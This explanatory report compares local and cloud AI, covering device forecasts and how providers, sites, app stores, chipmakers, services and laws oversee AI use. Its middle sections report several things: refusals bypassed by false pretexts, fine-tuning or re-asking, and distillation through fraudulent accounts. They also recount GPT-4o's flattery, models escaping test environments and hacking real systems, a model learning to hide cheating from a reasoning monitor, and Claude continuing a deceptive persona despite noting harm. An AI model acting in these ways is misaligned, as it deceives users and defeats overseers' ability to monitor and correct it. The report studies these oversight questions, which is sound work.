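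Shipment forecasts leave out people who get AI features through software updates to phones they already own. More than 250 million people had received limited AI features this way by late 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global GenAI Smartphone Cumulative Shipments Surpass 500 Million*.

### Who pays for the forecasts

Market research firms publish headline numbers to attract buyers for longer reports. Counterpoint Research names phone makers, chipmakers and "Big Tech" as clients, and Gartner sells to both technology companies and the executives who buy from them.

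Some of this research is closer to advertising. In a brief sponsored by AMD, Huang calls the company "a game changer" and urges companies to equip their staff with AI PCs now. Huang predicts in the text that more than 90% of PCs shipped in 2029 will have an NPU, but the figures in the brief's chart put the share at 87%.

*Don't fall behind* (Mainelli, 2026), sponsored by Qualcomm, another chipmaker, presents 2026 as a tipping point. Its evidence is a 2024 survey in which 75% of American organisations expected to have at least one Copilot+ PC by 2026. One PC is a low threshold for a company with thousands. In the same survey, 6% expected all their PCs to be Copilot+ PCs in 2024, when these made up about 1% of PCs shipped worldwide by IDC's count. Many respondents probably defined the category more loosely than IDC did.

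Sponsored sales figures can still be accurate, and IDC's first forecast for 2024 was close to its later count. But a chipmaker earns the same from a PC whether or not its owner ever uses the NPU, so the firms' clients have much more reason to pay for a count of devices than for a count of the answers those devices generate locally.

### What runs on the device by default

Mainelli gave a less flattering account in the IDC slides written with Ma, listing four reasons why the first AI devices moved so little inference out of data centres. Operating system makers promised more than they delivered, software companies did not write for the NPU, local AI had not turned out cheaper than the cloud, and cloud models were still vastly better. These reasons reinforce one another, since a software company has little incentive to support a chip that few customers use.

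Some Windows features use the NPU, including webcam effects and Recall, which takes screenshots so that people can search for things they did earlier. But when Microsoft said in late 2025 that it wanted to make every Windows 11 computer an AI PC, it relied mostly on cloud features. Engadget reports that the "Hey Copilot" voice command and Copilot Vision, which lets the assistant see the screen, both run in the cloud. Only one of the new features, which lets users right-click an email address to send a Zoom invitation, needed an NPU.

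When someone talks to Copilot on a new AI PC, the answer comes from a data centre, as it would on an older machine, because Microsoft designed the feature that way. Futurum Group (2025) found that most buyers were choosing mid-range AI PCs because the AI features they saw were still mostly cloud-based.

Mitchell described Apple's system as choosing between the device and Apple's servers for each request. Since 2026 the system has also involved Google. Counterpoint Research reports that Google's Gemini supports the rebuilt Siri that Apple has promised with iOS 27, while Apple keeps its own on-device AI. Although Google trained Gemini, an answer based on it could in principle come from the phone, Apple's servers or Google's servers. Only an answer from the phone would be local, but the phone's owner would hear the same voice in every case.

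Samsung similarly relies on Gemini for Galaxy AI and also has its own on-device models. The large Chinese phone makers use Gemini abroad and their own models in China. Each of these companies controls what the AI can access and how it fits into the rest of the phone. A company could move a class of requests between its servers and the phone with a software update, so a forecast based on what people prefer may leave out the main cause of a change in where requests run.

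What people do with these features is less clear. Counterpoint Research sees a gap between how many phones can run generative AI and how many have owners who regularly use it. In a survey that Huang cites, 220 American IT managers chose the most appealing benefit of AI PCs. Only 15% chose keeping data local and 17% lower cloud costs, both of which depend on where the model runs. The most popular answer, at 27%, was "increase innovation", which a cloud service could also claim to offer.

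### Downloads and users

These figures leave out people who install a model themselves. The best evidence about them comes from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) analysed its complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, or about 8 million a week on average.

Some of those downloads were clearly for personal machines. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, 16.4% of downloads were of versions from the LM Studio community, which prepares models for a program that runs them on an ordinary computer. Another 2.6% were of versions from a group that converts models for Apple's chips, bringing the total from these two sources to perhaps a fifth. But the most downloaded recent model, with 2.8%, was DeepSeek-R1. Its full version takes up more than 300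 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so few downloaders could have run it at home.

The total also includes many downloads unrelated to chatbots. Many of the most popular models of all time sort text or recognise objects in pictures. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automated tests repeatedly download a small model that hardly anyone uses. To reduce the effect of such downloads, the study's main analysis counts only those made when a model was less than a year old.

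Even a perfect count of downloads would not measure the number of users. Hugging Face counts at most one download per user per model per day, so someone who tries ten models in an afternoon counts ten times, and so does someone who downloads the same model on ten different days. A person who downloads a model once and uses it every day for two years counts once. So does a company that puts a model on a server for 50,000 customers, none of whom are using local AI. Models that come with an operating system are not downloaded from the site, so they are not counted. According to the study, downloads are a sign of relative attention and reuse but do not measure deployment.

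For home computers in 1984, a household survey showed the gap between machines sold and machines used. Nobody has an equivalent survey for downloaded models. The 88.7% figure is the share of questions that some local model could answer, so it doesn't measure how much people use local models.

Cloud providers can count use directly, because every request passes through their servers. Most of the AI that people seek out seems to run in the cloud. In late 2025, Engadget named ChatGPT, OpenAI's video generator Sora and Microsoft's Copilot as features people actually want to use, and noted that most of their processing happens in the cloud. It called on-device jobs, such as transcribing sensitive audio, relatively niche for now.

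User counts also don't measure how much each person uses AI, and one agent task can consume hundreds of times as many tokens as a chat.

### 80% of requests and 1% of tokens

Suppose that people make 100 requests. Eighty are chats of 500 tokens each, which their own devices answer. The other 20 are agent tasks of 200,000 tokens each, which go to a data centre. The numbers are invented, but they show how far apart two honest measures can be:

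local tokens = 80 × 500 = 40,000

cloud tokens = 20 × 200,000 = 4,000,000

Local AI answers 80% of the requests but produces about 1% of the tokens. If most people got the local model without choosing it, it is the default by this report's definition, even though the load on data centres would barely increase if it disappeared.

The result holds even if agent tasks are uncommon. The table keeps the same sizes and changes how many of the requests are agent tasks, or where they run.

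| Case | Local share of requests | Local share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20% are agent tasks, in the cloud | 80% | 1% |
| 2% are agent tasks, in the cloud | 98% | 11% |
| One in 401 is an agent task, in the cloud | 99.8% | 50% |
| 20% are agent tasks, run locally, with the chats in the cloud | 20% | 99% |

The last case is plausible. Owned hardware pays off best on long agent tasks, so a programmer might run agents overnight on a desktop and still ask ChatGPT for a recipe. If many people did this, local AI would produce most of the tokens while most questions still went to providers.

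For now, the first cases are closer to what the industry expects. According to an IDC report quoted in GamesBeat's *60% of enterprises are deploying AI PCs*, agents typically run in the cloud today, though IDC expects PCs to play a key role later. Mainelli and Ma expect devices to coordinate agents and process sensor data, and the cloud to do the heavy reasoning. That reasoning uses most of the tokens that go into an answer. A device that constantly interprets its camera feed might also use many tokens, but those belong in the separate tally for automatic requests because its owner would not have asked it anything.

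Counting people gives yet another result. If the 100 requests came from 20 people who each had four chats and one agent task, all 20 used both local AI and the cloud, so it would be accurate to report 100% penetration for either.

### Which forecasts anyone can score

Predictions about the share of AI use that runs locally tend to be much vaguer than those about devices. Tom's Guide's *I get asked about local AI all the time*, from June 2026, predicts that most everyday AI will run privately on people's own devices and that the cloud will become a backup. Its writer, Amanda Caswell, says she would "put real money on" this and six other predictions, but she names no amount or odds. She also gives no date, so the prediction could still be called right in 2040.

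In August 2025, Gartner predicted that by the end of 2026, 40% of software vendors would prioritise investment in AI that runs directly on PCs, up from 2% in 2024. The forecast has a number and a date, but "prioritise" is vague, and only a survey using Gartner's wording could check it. Gartner also expected several small language models to run locally on PCs in 2026, up from none in 2023. People were already running small models on their own machines in 2023, so "none" is correct only if Gartner meant models that come with the PC.

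| Forecast | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| AI PCs are 55% of PCs shipped in 2026 (Gartner, August 2025) | Gartner's count for the year |
| 912 million AI phones ship in 2028 (IDC, July 2024) | IDC's count, with the 2024 definition |
| NPUs are in 87% of PCs shipped in 2029 (IDC, November 2025) | IDC's count, with the same definition |
| 40% of software vendors prioritise AI on PCs by the end of 2026 (Gartner, August 2025) | A survey that defines "prioritise" |
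| Most everyday AI runs on the device (Tom's Guide, June 2026) | Nothing, without a date and a measure |

The first three forecasts could come true even if local AI stayed niche. None of the five has a published stake, so the forecasters would suffer little beyond some embarrassment if they were wrong.

A forecast of use might instead be that, in December 2028, the built-in assistants on American phones will answer at least 30% of users' questions without contacting a server. Apple, Google and Samsung could settle it by publishing how they route requests. If they did not, researchers could put a sample of phones in flight mode, ask each a fixed list of ordinary questions and count the answers. This would give only an upper limit, because a phone that can answer offline may still use a server when it has a connection.

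## What a provider can see and stop

A company's choice of where to process a user's question also determines who can monitor it. If a phone sends the question to a data centre, the provider can act before the model processes it, while the model is generating an answer, and afterwards for as long as the provider keeps a record. The provider loses nearly all of these opportunities when the model runs on the user's own device.

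### From sign-up to suspension

A provider usually has a user's email address, payment card and network address, and it can turn away people from certain countries. Odd patterns in these records can reveal a suspicious user before anyone reads a conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an account with a randomly generated email address, whose logins came through relay servers that a banned group of accounts had also used. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

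A filter called a classifier scores each incoming request for signs of forbidden use, and another can check the answer as the model writes it. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic's most capable models now have filters that block prohibited hacking requests immediately. Anthropic also uses probes, small programs that look for warning signs in the model's internal calculations. Only someone running the model can do this.

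Filters are bound to make mistakes, and when misuse is rare, most of their alarms can be false. As an invented example, suppose a provider handles a billion requests a day, of which one in 100,000 is harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless ones. It would catch 9,500 harmful requests, miss 500 and flag about a million harmless ones, so 99% of its alarms would be false. A provider might therefore use many of its alarms only to choose which accounts to examine more closely.

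Guru and colleagues rank those accounts by adding scores for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their factors, so someone who had built working malware but not yet used it would score zero. With addition, that person still gets a high enough score to attract attention.

Stored conversations let investigators see patterns that no single request reveals. Anthropic found that a buyer was evading export controls, though each of the buyer's price enquiries and supplier searches looked mundane. Users also disclose a lot about themselves. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes people running a covert influence campaign who asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports, which described how they tried to avoid detection.

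The provider can then close the accounts and warn other companies. It can also replace or retire a model for everyone, which matters because older models often have weaker filters. One biology researcher spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 about work that the filters on newer models would have blocked. When Anthropic retired that model, the researcher moved to another weak one. Anthropic judged that these models had helped mainly with clerical work and study planning, and much less than a newer model could have.

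### What the threat reports record

OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of accounts in the about 20 months to October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The total number banned was higher, because the study included only accounts with enough detail to analyse. About 80% of the 832 had misused Claude Code, and Anthropic could see what the users were doing even though the program was on their own machines.

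The share of those accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. The sample contains only accounts that Anthropic caught and banned, so it can't show what fraction of misuse the company catches.

There is better evidence that filters can deter people. Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, tried to collect Claude Fable 5's answers to hacking problems to train its own model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up on Fable because the filters spoiled the results. Its staff continued the attempt with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, expressly because they thought the safeguards on both were weaker.

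Users can also get past a refusal by giving an innocent reason for their request. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a user who got hacking help from Gemini, after a refusal, by claiming to be in a hacking contest. Anthropic concludes that no filter can reliably determine a user's intent when the research could lead to either a medicine or a weapon. Its filter is designed to stop novices from making known weapons, so it let two such projects on toxins proceed largely unimpeded.

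Providers notice some misuse late or only with outside help. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam operation after a lead from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Anthropic describes criminals who stole a customer's API key, the code that lets the customer's software use Claude, and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Another attacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that its requests blended in with the owners'. In both cases, the account records pointed to innocent customers.

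Closing accounts often delays an operator only briefly. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a worrying request about a virus, and investigators traced it to a platform that resold access to dozens of researchers in regions where Anthropic does not offer its service. Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the relay networks, but the operator was back within days. The operator then changed the platform so that requests Claude would refuse went to models with looser rules.

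The largest failure Anthropic reports involved the copying of Claude's abilities. Between May and July 2026, it counted more than 151 million exchanges that it attributes to Alibaba, which it says used Claude's reasoning to help train the Qwen models. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba shifted its traffic to a second pool. Qwen models are among the best that fit on a laptop or gaming card. If Anthropic's account is right, some of their abilities came from a model whose provider was trying to prevent such copying. Anthropic also warns that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copy.

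A provider may also see only a small part of an operation. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that a fake research centre run by Russians in Latin America published mostly original work by local employees, who apparently did not know who they worked for. OpenAI could close the Russians' accounts, but the employees could continue their research without those accounts. One military researcher in Anthropic's report had connected the same software to Claude and to a model on an internal network, and Anthropic could not see the requests sent to the internal model.

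### When the model is at fault

Providers also have to deal with faults that no user caused. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people excessively, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that results from the usual tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

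By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded from users' reactions that the update was a mistake. That night it changed the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users got the old model back within four or five days of the update, without installing anything.

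OpenAI's data on users did not help at first, because people in the trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI thinks training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed to the flattery. Running the model centrally helped OpenAI fix the problem more than it helped find it. It had also let OpenAI give everyone the faulty version.

An agent can do more damage in four days than a flattering chatbot can. Johnson (2026) writes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies turned out in the summer of 2026 to have escaped from internal test environments, and that some hacked into real systems while pursuing a goal. The companies had full control of the hardware and could record everything the models did, but access to those records did not guarantee that anyone would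 intervene in time.

A provider can have a second model read the first one's reasoning while it works. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2025 on a model that cheated at programming tasks. A monitor that read the reasoning caught much more of the cheating than one that saw only the actions, because the model often wrote down what it was about to do. But when the researchers also penalised the model for reasoning that the monitor flagged, it learned to cheat without writing about it. This is a reason for providers to use such a monitor to catch misbehaviour but not to train the model.

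A model's reasoning can also expose misuse by people. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. These characters exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the deception. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude identified harm to the user in its reasoning but still replied in character. A monitor reading that reasoning could have alerted Anthropic even though Claude did not refuse.

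### A release that waits for its filters

In late November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require," according to the explanation Johnson quotes. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

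News stories tended to merge the pause on releases with another decision announced in the same essay, a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) distinguishes the two. The training delay has a target month, although Anthropic may extend it, while the pause on releases lasts until the filters are good enough. Models already on sale stayed available, including Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9.

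The pause is evidence that a provider will sometimes refuse to sell a model without its filters, but it is weaker evidence that the industry will. Anthropic set the standard itself, decides when it has met that standard, and could change its mind if the pause became too expensive. Rojas notes that OpenAI and Google have kept updating their models frequently. A customer who wants a more capable model next month can buy one from a competitor.

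### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Many AI developers and providers rent servers from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so governments can also seek oversight through these companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud companies protect AI systems from theft, keep records for regulators, verify what customers do, and cut off those who break the rules.

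They argued that much of this would not require reading customers' data. A cloud company already knows how many chips a customer rents, how long they run and roughly how they communicate, and can use this to distinguish large-scale training from inference. It can also estimate the amount of computing:

calculations ≈ chips × calculations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

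The 2023 US executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ calculations for training most kinds of model. To reach it, a customer would need to run 30,000 chips for about three and a half months, assuming each chip can do 900 trillion calculations a second and runs at 40% of full speed. A cloud company would almost certainly notice use on that scale.

A cloud company is much less likely to notice someone misusing a finished model. Even Kimi K3 needs at most 32 chips per copy, which is an ordinary order size. The company would know who paid and could switch the servers off, but the chip count would be the same whether the customer was translating manuals or planning a fraud. The company would have to read the requests to tell the difference, and that would remove the privacy advantage of Heim and colleagues' proposal.

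In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. A year later, President Trump revoked the executive order that called for the reporting. Amodei's November 2026 essay may revive interest in such records. According to Johnson, one of its two suggestions for slowing AI development is to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Somebody would have to measure that use. Cloud companies could do it for their tenants, but not for developers that own their data centres.

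Identity checks may be the more immediately useful part of the proposal. Several people in Anthropic's report rented ordinary servers in the United States and sent their requests through them to look like American customers. Anthropic saw only the servers' addresses, while the rental companies had at least payment records, though those could be false too.

### Privacy, power and disclosure

The records a provider uses to detect misuse also contain other people's private information. Anthropic reports that Moonshot AI secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days. The customers believed they were using Kimi and had never agreed to deal with Anthropic. In the forwarded requests, Anthropic's investigators found working passwords from several Chinese companies and surveillance data about a particular person. Investigators also linked nine accounts to a group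 developing military drones and found that eight had been used only for ordinary freelance work, which the investigators could hardly have learned without examining those accounts.

Businesses can often buy a zero-retention contract, under which the provider does not store their requests and answers. Filters can still check each request as it passes, but investigators have no stored conversations to review. The virus researchers' platform used such a service to hide its content, and its users still reached Claude through companies with these contracts after Anthropic banned the operator's accounts. Anthropic now argues that safe access to its most advanced biology abilities requires some data retention and checks on users' identities.

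For the law firm with confidential files, a zero-retention contract is a cheaper alternative to a $7,000 desktop. If providers stop offering those contracts for their best models, the firm will have more reason to buy the desktop. Stricter oversight in data centres may therefore push some customers towards machines that nobody oversees, and people with something to hide would have the strongest reason to switch.

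Oversight by providers also gives a few companies power over who may use an increasingly important tool. Anthropic banned the two toxin researchers for using Claude from an unsupported region, and it does not claim that any of the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. It wants to offer the most sensitive abilities only through programmes for trusted users, so its staff would decide which laboratories qualify. Competition limits this power, since a rejected laboratory can try another provider. But Zhipu also turned to another provider when Fable's filters got in its way.

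Anthropic says that providers can see threats that even governments cannot. Everyone else relies on what the companies publish, and Anthropic says the cases it publishes are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. In some of them, Anthropic accuses its competitors of wrongdoing based on logs that only it holds. Amodei admits of the company's long safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

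Anthropic has since given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, what it calls employee-like access to its models. The evaluators may find things the company would have left out, but for now their access depends on Anthropic's invitation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation based partly on embedded evaluators, testing and auditing.

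## Oversight when the model runs on the user's own device

OpenAI could withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users within days because every answer came from its own servers. It has no such control over gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison and puts the model's downloads at more than three million a month. If OpenAI found a dangerous fault in gpt-oss-120b, it could publish a warning and a better version, but the copies people already have would keep working.

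### What disappears

Four of a provider's safeguards don't work when someone runs downloaded weights offline. The provider has no logs, so nobody can look for suspicious patterns across thousands of users. Police who seize a laptop may find a history on it, but only if its owner kept one. A developer can publish a filter with the weights, but it is a separate program that the user can leave out. There is also no account to suspend and no way to recall the model.

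Much less disappears when the local model is part of a phone's operating system, because the phone's maker still controls the software around it.

| Function | Model in a data centre | Model built into a phone | Downloaded weights, run offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Provider keeps them, unless a contract forbids it | Phone maker decides what leaves the phone | Owner keeps or deletes them |
| Filters | Provider runs them | Phone maker can build them in | Owner can remove them |
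| Suspension | Provider closes the account | Phone maker could switch the feature off | Nobody can do it |
| Recall | Provider replaces the model for everyone | Phone maker sends an update | Nobody can do it |

Local AI could therefore become the default while most people remain subject to oversight, since they would be using the model that came with their phone. The people in the last column may be few, but they include anyone who chose a local model to avoid being watched.

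### Before release

A developer has full control of an open-weight model only until it publishes the weights. Safeguards added before then don't reduce users' privacy, because they apply to the model rather than its users. They cover only the models of developers who adopt them, either voluntarily or because a law requires it.

Testing an open-weight model properly means testing what it can do after someone has modified it, usually by fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on a small set of new examples. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release. Governments often test even later. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) three weeks after the weights came out. It rated the model's safeguards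 and security "mixed", but the assessment came too late to affect the copies already in circulation.

The most common built-in safeguard is training a model to refuse harmful requests, and it is weak. Casper and colleagues report that outside testers have needed at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning to undo even methods designed to resist tampering. Sometimes no modification is necessary. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

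Removing dangerous material from the training data works better, because there is nothing to recover from a model that never learned it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models from scratch without biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. The models had 6.9 billion weights, small enough for an ordinary laptop. The researchers used a list of keywords to find suspect documents and, in some versions, a small classifier to select which of these to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the models did no worse in other subjects. They resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as earlier methods had withstood.

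The cost of computing is a modest obstacle. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost roughly $70 at $2 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues expect the training material to be harder to get than the computing. They used a collection of harmless but related texts that, together with its tests, had cost over $200,000 to make.

The filtered models also answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, and an agent with web search could find such a passage itself. A second safeguard made it harder to get answers this way, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the right passage may gain little from the model anyway.

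Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best for whole areas of science and poorly for general habits such as refusing requests. They leave open whether it works for hacking, since attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Safeguards are also hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026), which tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, found that earlier studies had used different attacks and measures of success.

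A developer can also release a model in stages. In August 2026 Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), only selected security partners had access in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published all 320 billion weights under a permissive licence. Two weeks is hardly enough time to repair the software the model could attack, though it may be enough to find a fault in the model itself.

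### Sites that distribute models

People get most open-weight models from a few websites, especially Hugging Face. The operators of such a site can examine the files and count downloads, but they cannot see how people use the models afterward. Their rules bind only the site's users. This kind of oversight intrudes little on privacy unless the site requires downloaders to verify their identity.

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The site's policy forbids models designed for breaking into systems or writing malicious code, but a model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for either. In early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator advertised for offensive hacking. It left up another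 version by the same creator, also without safeguards, and did not explain why it treated the two differently.

The developer of a free program that removes a model's refusals told Stokel-Walker that it merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, replied in effect that determined criminals could do this themselves, but that offering the result to everyone is another matter. Both are right, but Woodward's point is the better guide to what a site can achieve by removing a model, which deters people who want a finished product but does little to stop people with some skill.

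The problem is worse with image tools. In *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, Stan (2026) reports that a European watchdog tried nine of Hugging Face's top image tools, and seven would undress a woman on a plain request. Casper and colleagues note that sites struggle to check so many models. New methods can sometimes infer from a model's weights alone which model it descends from, which would help a site recognise a banned model under a new name. But a site's checks don't reach copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere.

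### The operating system and the app store

A smartphone runs programs on the device itself, but Apple or Google largely decides which ones its owner can easily install. Either company can refuse an app that contains a harmful model or remove it from the store. These controls apply to nearly all phone owners and intrude little on their privacy, since reviewers examine the app rather than its users, but they limit what people can do with a device they own.

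The European Union already relies on this control. On December 2, 2026, it asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, app stores are often the main way people reach these apps. But app stores have the least control over the more capable local models, because the machines with enough memory to run them are Windows, Mac and Linux computers, where people can install programs from anywhere.

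An operating system could also monitor what a local model writes. Microsoft's Recall, which takes pictures of the screen, shows that this is technically possible. The best evidence of how people would react comes from a plan Apple announced in August 2021 to find known images of child sexual abuse on American iPhones. The phone would compute a fingerprint of each photo before uploading it to iCloud, Apple's storage service, and compare it with fingerprints of images that child-protection organisations had identified. After about 30 matches, Apple's staff could look at the matching photos and report the owner. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

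Privacy groups and security researchers objected that a government could order Apple to search for other things, such as political pictures, by adding fingerprints to the list. Within two weeks, researchers had extracted the fingerprinting program from an iPhone and produced two different images that it treated as the same. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

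Scanning what people write to a local model would be harder to defend than Apple's photo scanner, which only had to recognise known pictures and checked only photos being uploaded to Apple's servers. A scanner for AI would have to judge new text that was never going to leave the device, and would make many more mistakes. It would also take away the privacy that many people choose local AI for. Apple kept a related feature that blurs nude pictures in children's messages and reports nothing to Apple. Phone makers could probably add similar filters to their built-in models without the same backlash, but the filters would protect only people who left them on.

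### Chips

A chip has no practical way to detect the purpose of its calculations, so controls on chips mostly restrict who can buy them or which programs they will run. Export controls restrict who can buy them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help after developers publish a model's weights, but only at the right points in the supply chain. They restrict sellers of powerful data-centre chips but don't affect laptops that people already own.

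The second kind is hardware locking, which ties a model to approved, secure chips. Casper and colleagues doubt that it would be useful outside a few niches, because it needs specialised hardware and the range of open models changes constantly. A model locked this way would also not be open-weight in the usual sense. To control open-weight models, governments would instead have to make ordinary chips reject any model that some authority had not approved. That requirement would affect everyone, including researchers and hobbyists, but would not cover devices sold before it took effect. The check itself need not reveal much about the owner, but reporting which models the chip ran would.

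In 2021 NVIDIA tried something similar for commercial reasons. It sold gaming cards that detected the calculations used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and ran them at half speed, so that gamers could find cards to buy. NVIDIA soon disabled the limit by accident in a test version of its software, and in 2022 a mining company released a program that bypassed it completely. Mining was a single well-known calculation, which made it much easier to recognise than a harmful use of a language model.

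### Banks, websites and laboratories

A model can run offline, but an agent needs outside services to move money or order goods. *Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes three measures: identifiers that show others which agent they are dealing with, real-time monitoring, and logs of what agents do. A provider can apply all three to agents in its own data centre. For agents on people's own machines, Chan and colleagues would rely on other companies whose services the agents need.

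If a local agent tries to pay an invoice, the bank could ask it for an identifier linked to the account holder, check whether that person has allowed the agent to spend this much, and keep a record of the payment. The bank would see the payment but not the conversation that led to it. It could refuse agents without an identifier, much as it refuses customers without identification.

This applies only to agents that use the service, so it does not affect text or pictures someone makes offline. An owner can also let an agent log in as if it were a person. It is therefore safer to check a dangerous action itself, whoever or whatever requests it. Many companies that make DNA to order already screen both orders and customers, mostly voluntarily, and their checks work the same way whether a buyer got help from Claude, a laptop model or a textbook.

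Services such as banks already keep these records, so the added loss of privacy can be small. It would be much larger if every website demanded the same identifier, because companies could combine their records and follow one person's agents across the internet. Chan and colleagues themselves discuss the risks to privacy and the risk of concentrating power.

There is little evidence for agent identifiers but good evidence that services notice harm that providers miss. OpenAI learned of the Cambodian scam operation from WhatsApp, where the scammers were approaching people. WhatsApp could have noticed the operation just as easily if the scammers had used a local model, but it would have had no model provider to notify.

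### Products, possession and use

Laws can apply to the company that supplies a model, to a person who has it or to a person who misuses it. The EU's ban on nudification apps covers suppliers and people who misuse a model. According to the wording quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), it prohibits selling, supplying or using AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

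Many general image models could make such pictures, so the law had to define when their developers are responsible. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a supplier breaks the ban if it intends the system for this purpose, or if such pictures are a foreseeable and repeatable result and it has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. Those measures can include cleaning the training data, and what counts as reasonable depends partly on how the supplier releases the model, such as whether it is open source. The measures must withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". A developer that filtered its data carefully would therefore probably not be liable for what somebody did after retraining the model. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaign group, had asked for this kind of protection, warning that a ban could otherwise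 go too far against open-source developers.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still reachable in the EU on the day the ban took effect. The ten had drawn over 38 million visits worldwide in October. One day is too short to judge a law, but public websites are easier to police than local models because they have operators and web addresses. If someone makes the same pictures on a gaming PC, the authorities are likely to hear about it only when a victim finds a picture.

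The ban may not apply to that person. The AI Act of 2024 exempts purely personal, non-professional use from its duties for users, which leaves such use to national criminal law. Some governments want to go further and punish possession, as the British government proposed in 2025 for AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse material. Such a law can apply before anyone uses the tool, but police have to search private devices to enforce it, which makes it the most intrusive of the three approaches. It is harder to justify for a general language model, which has lawful uses, than for a tool that has none.

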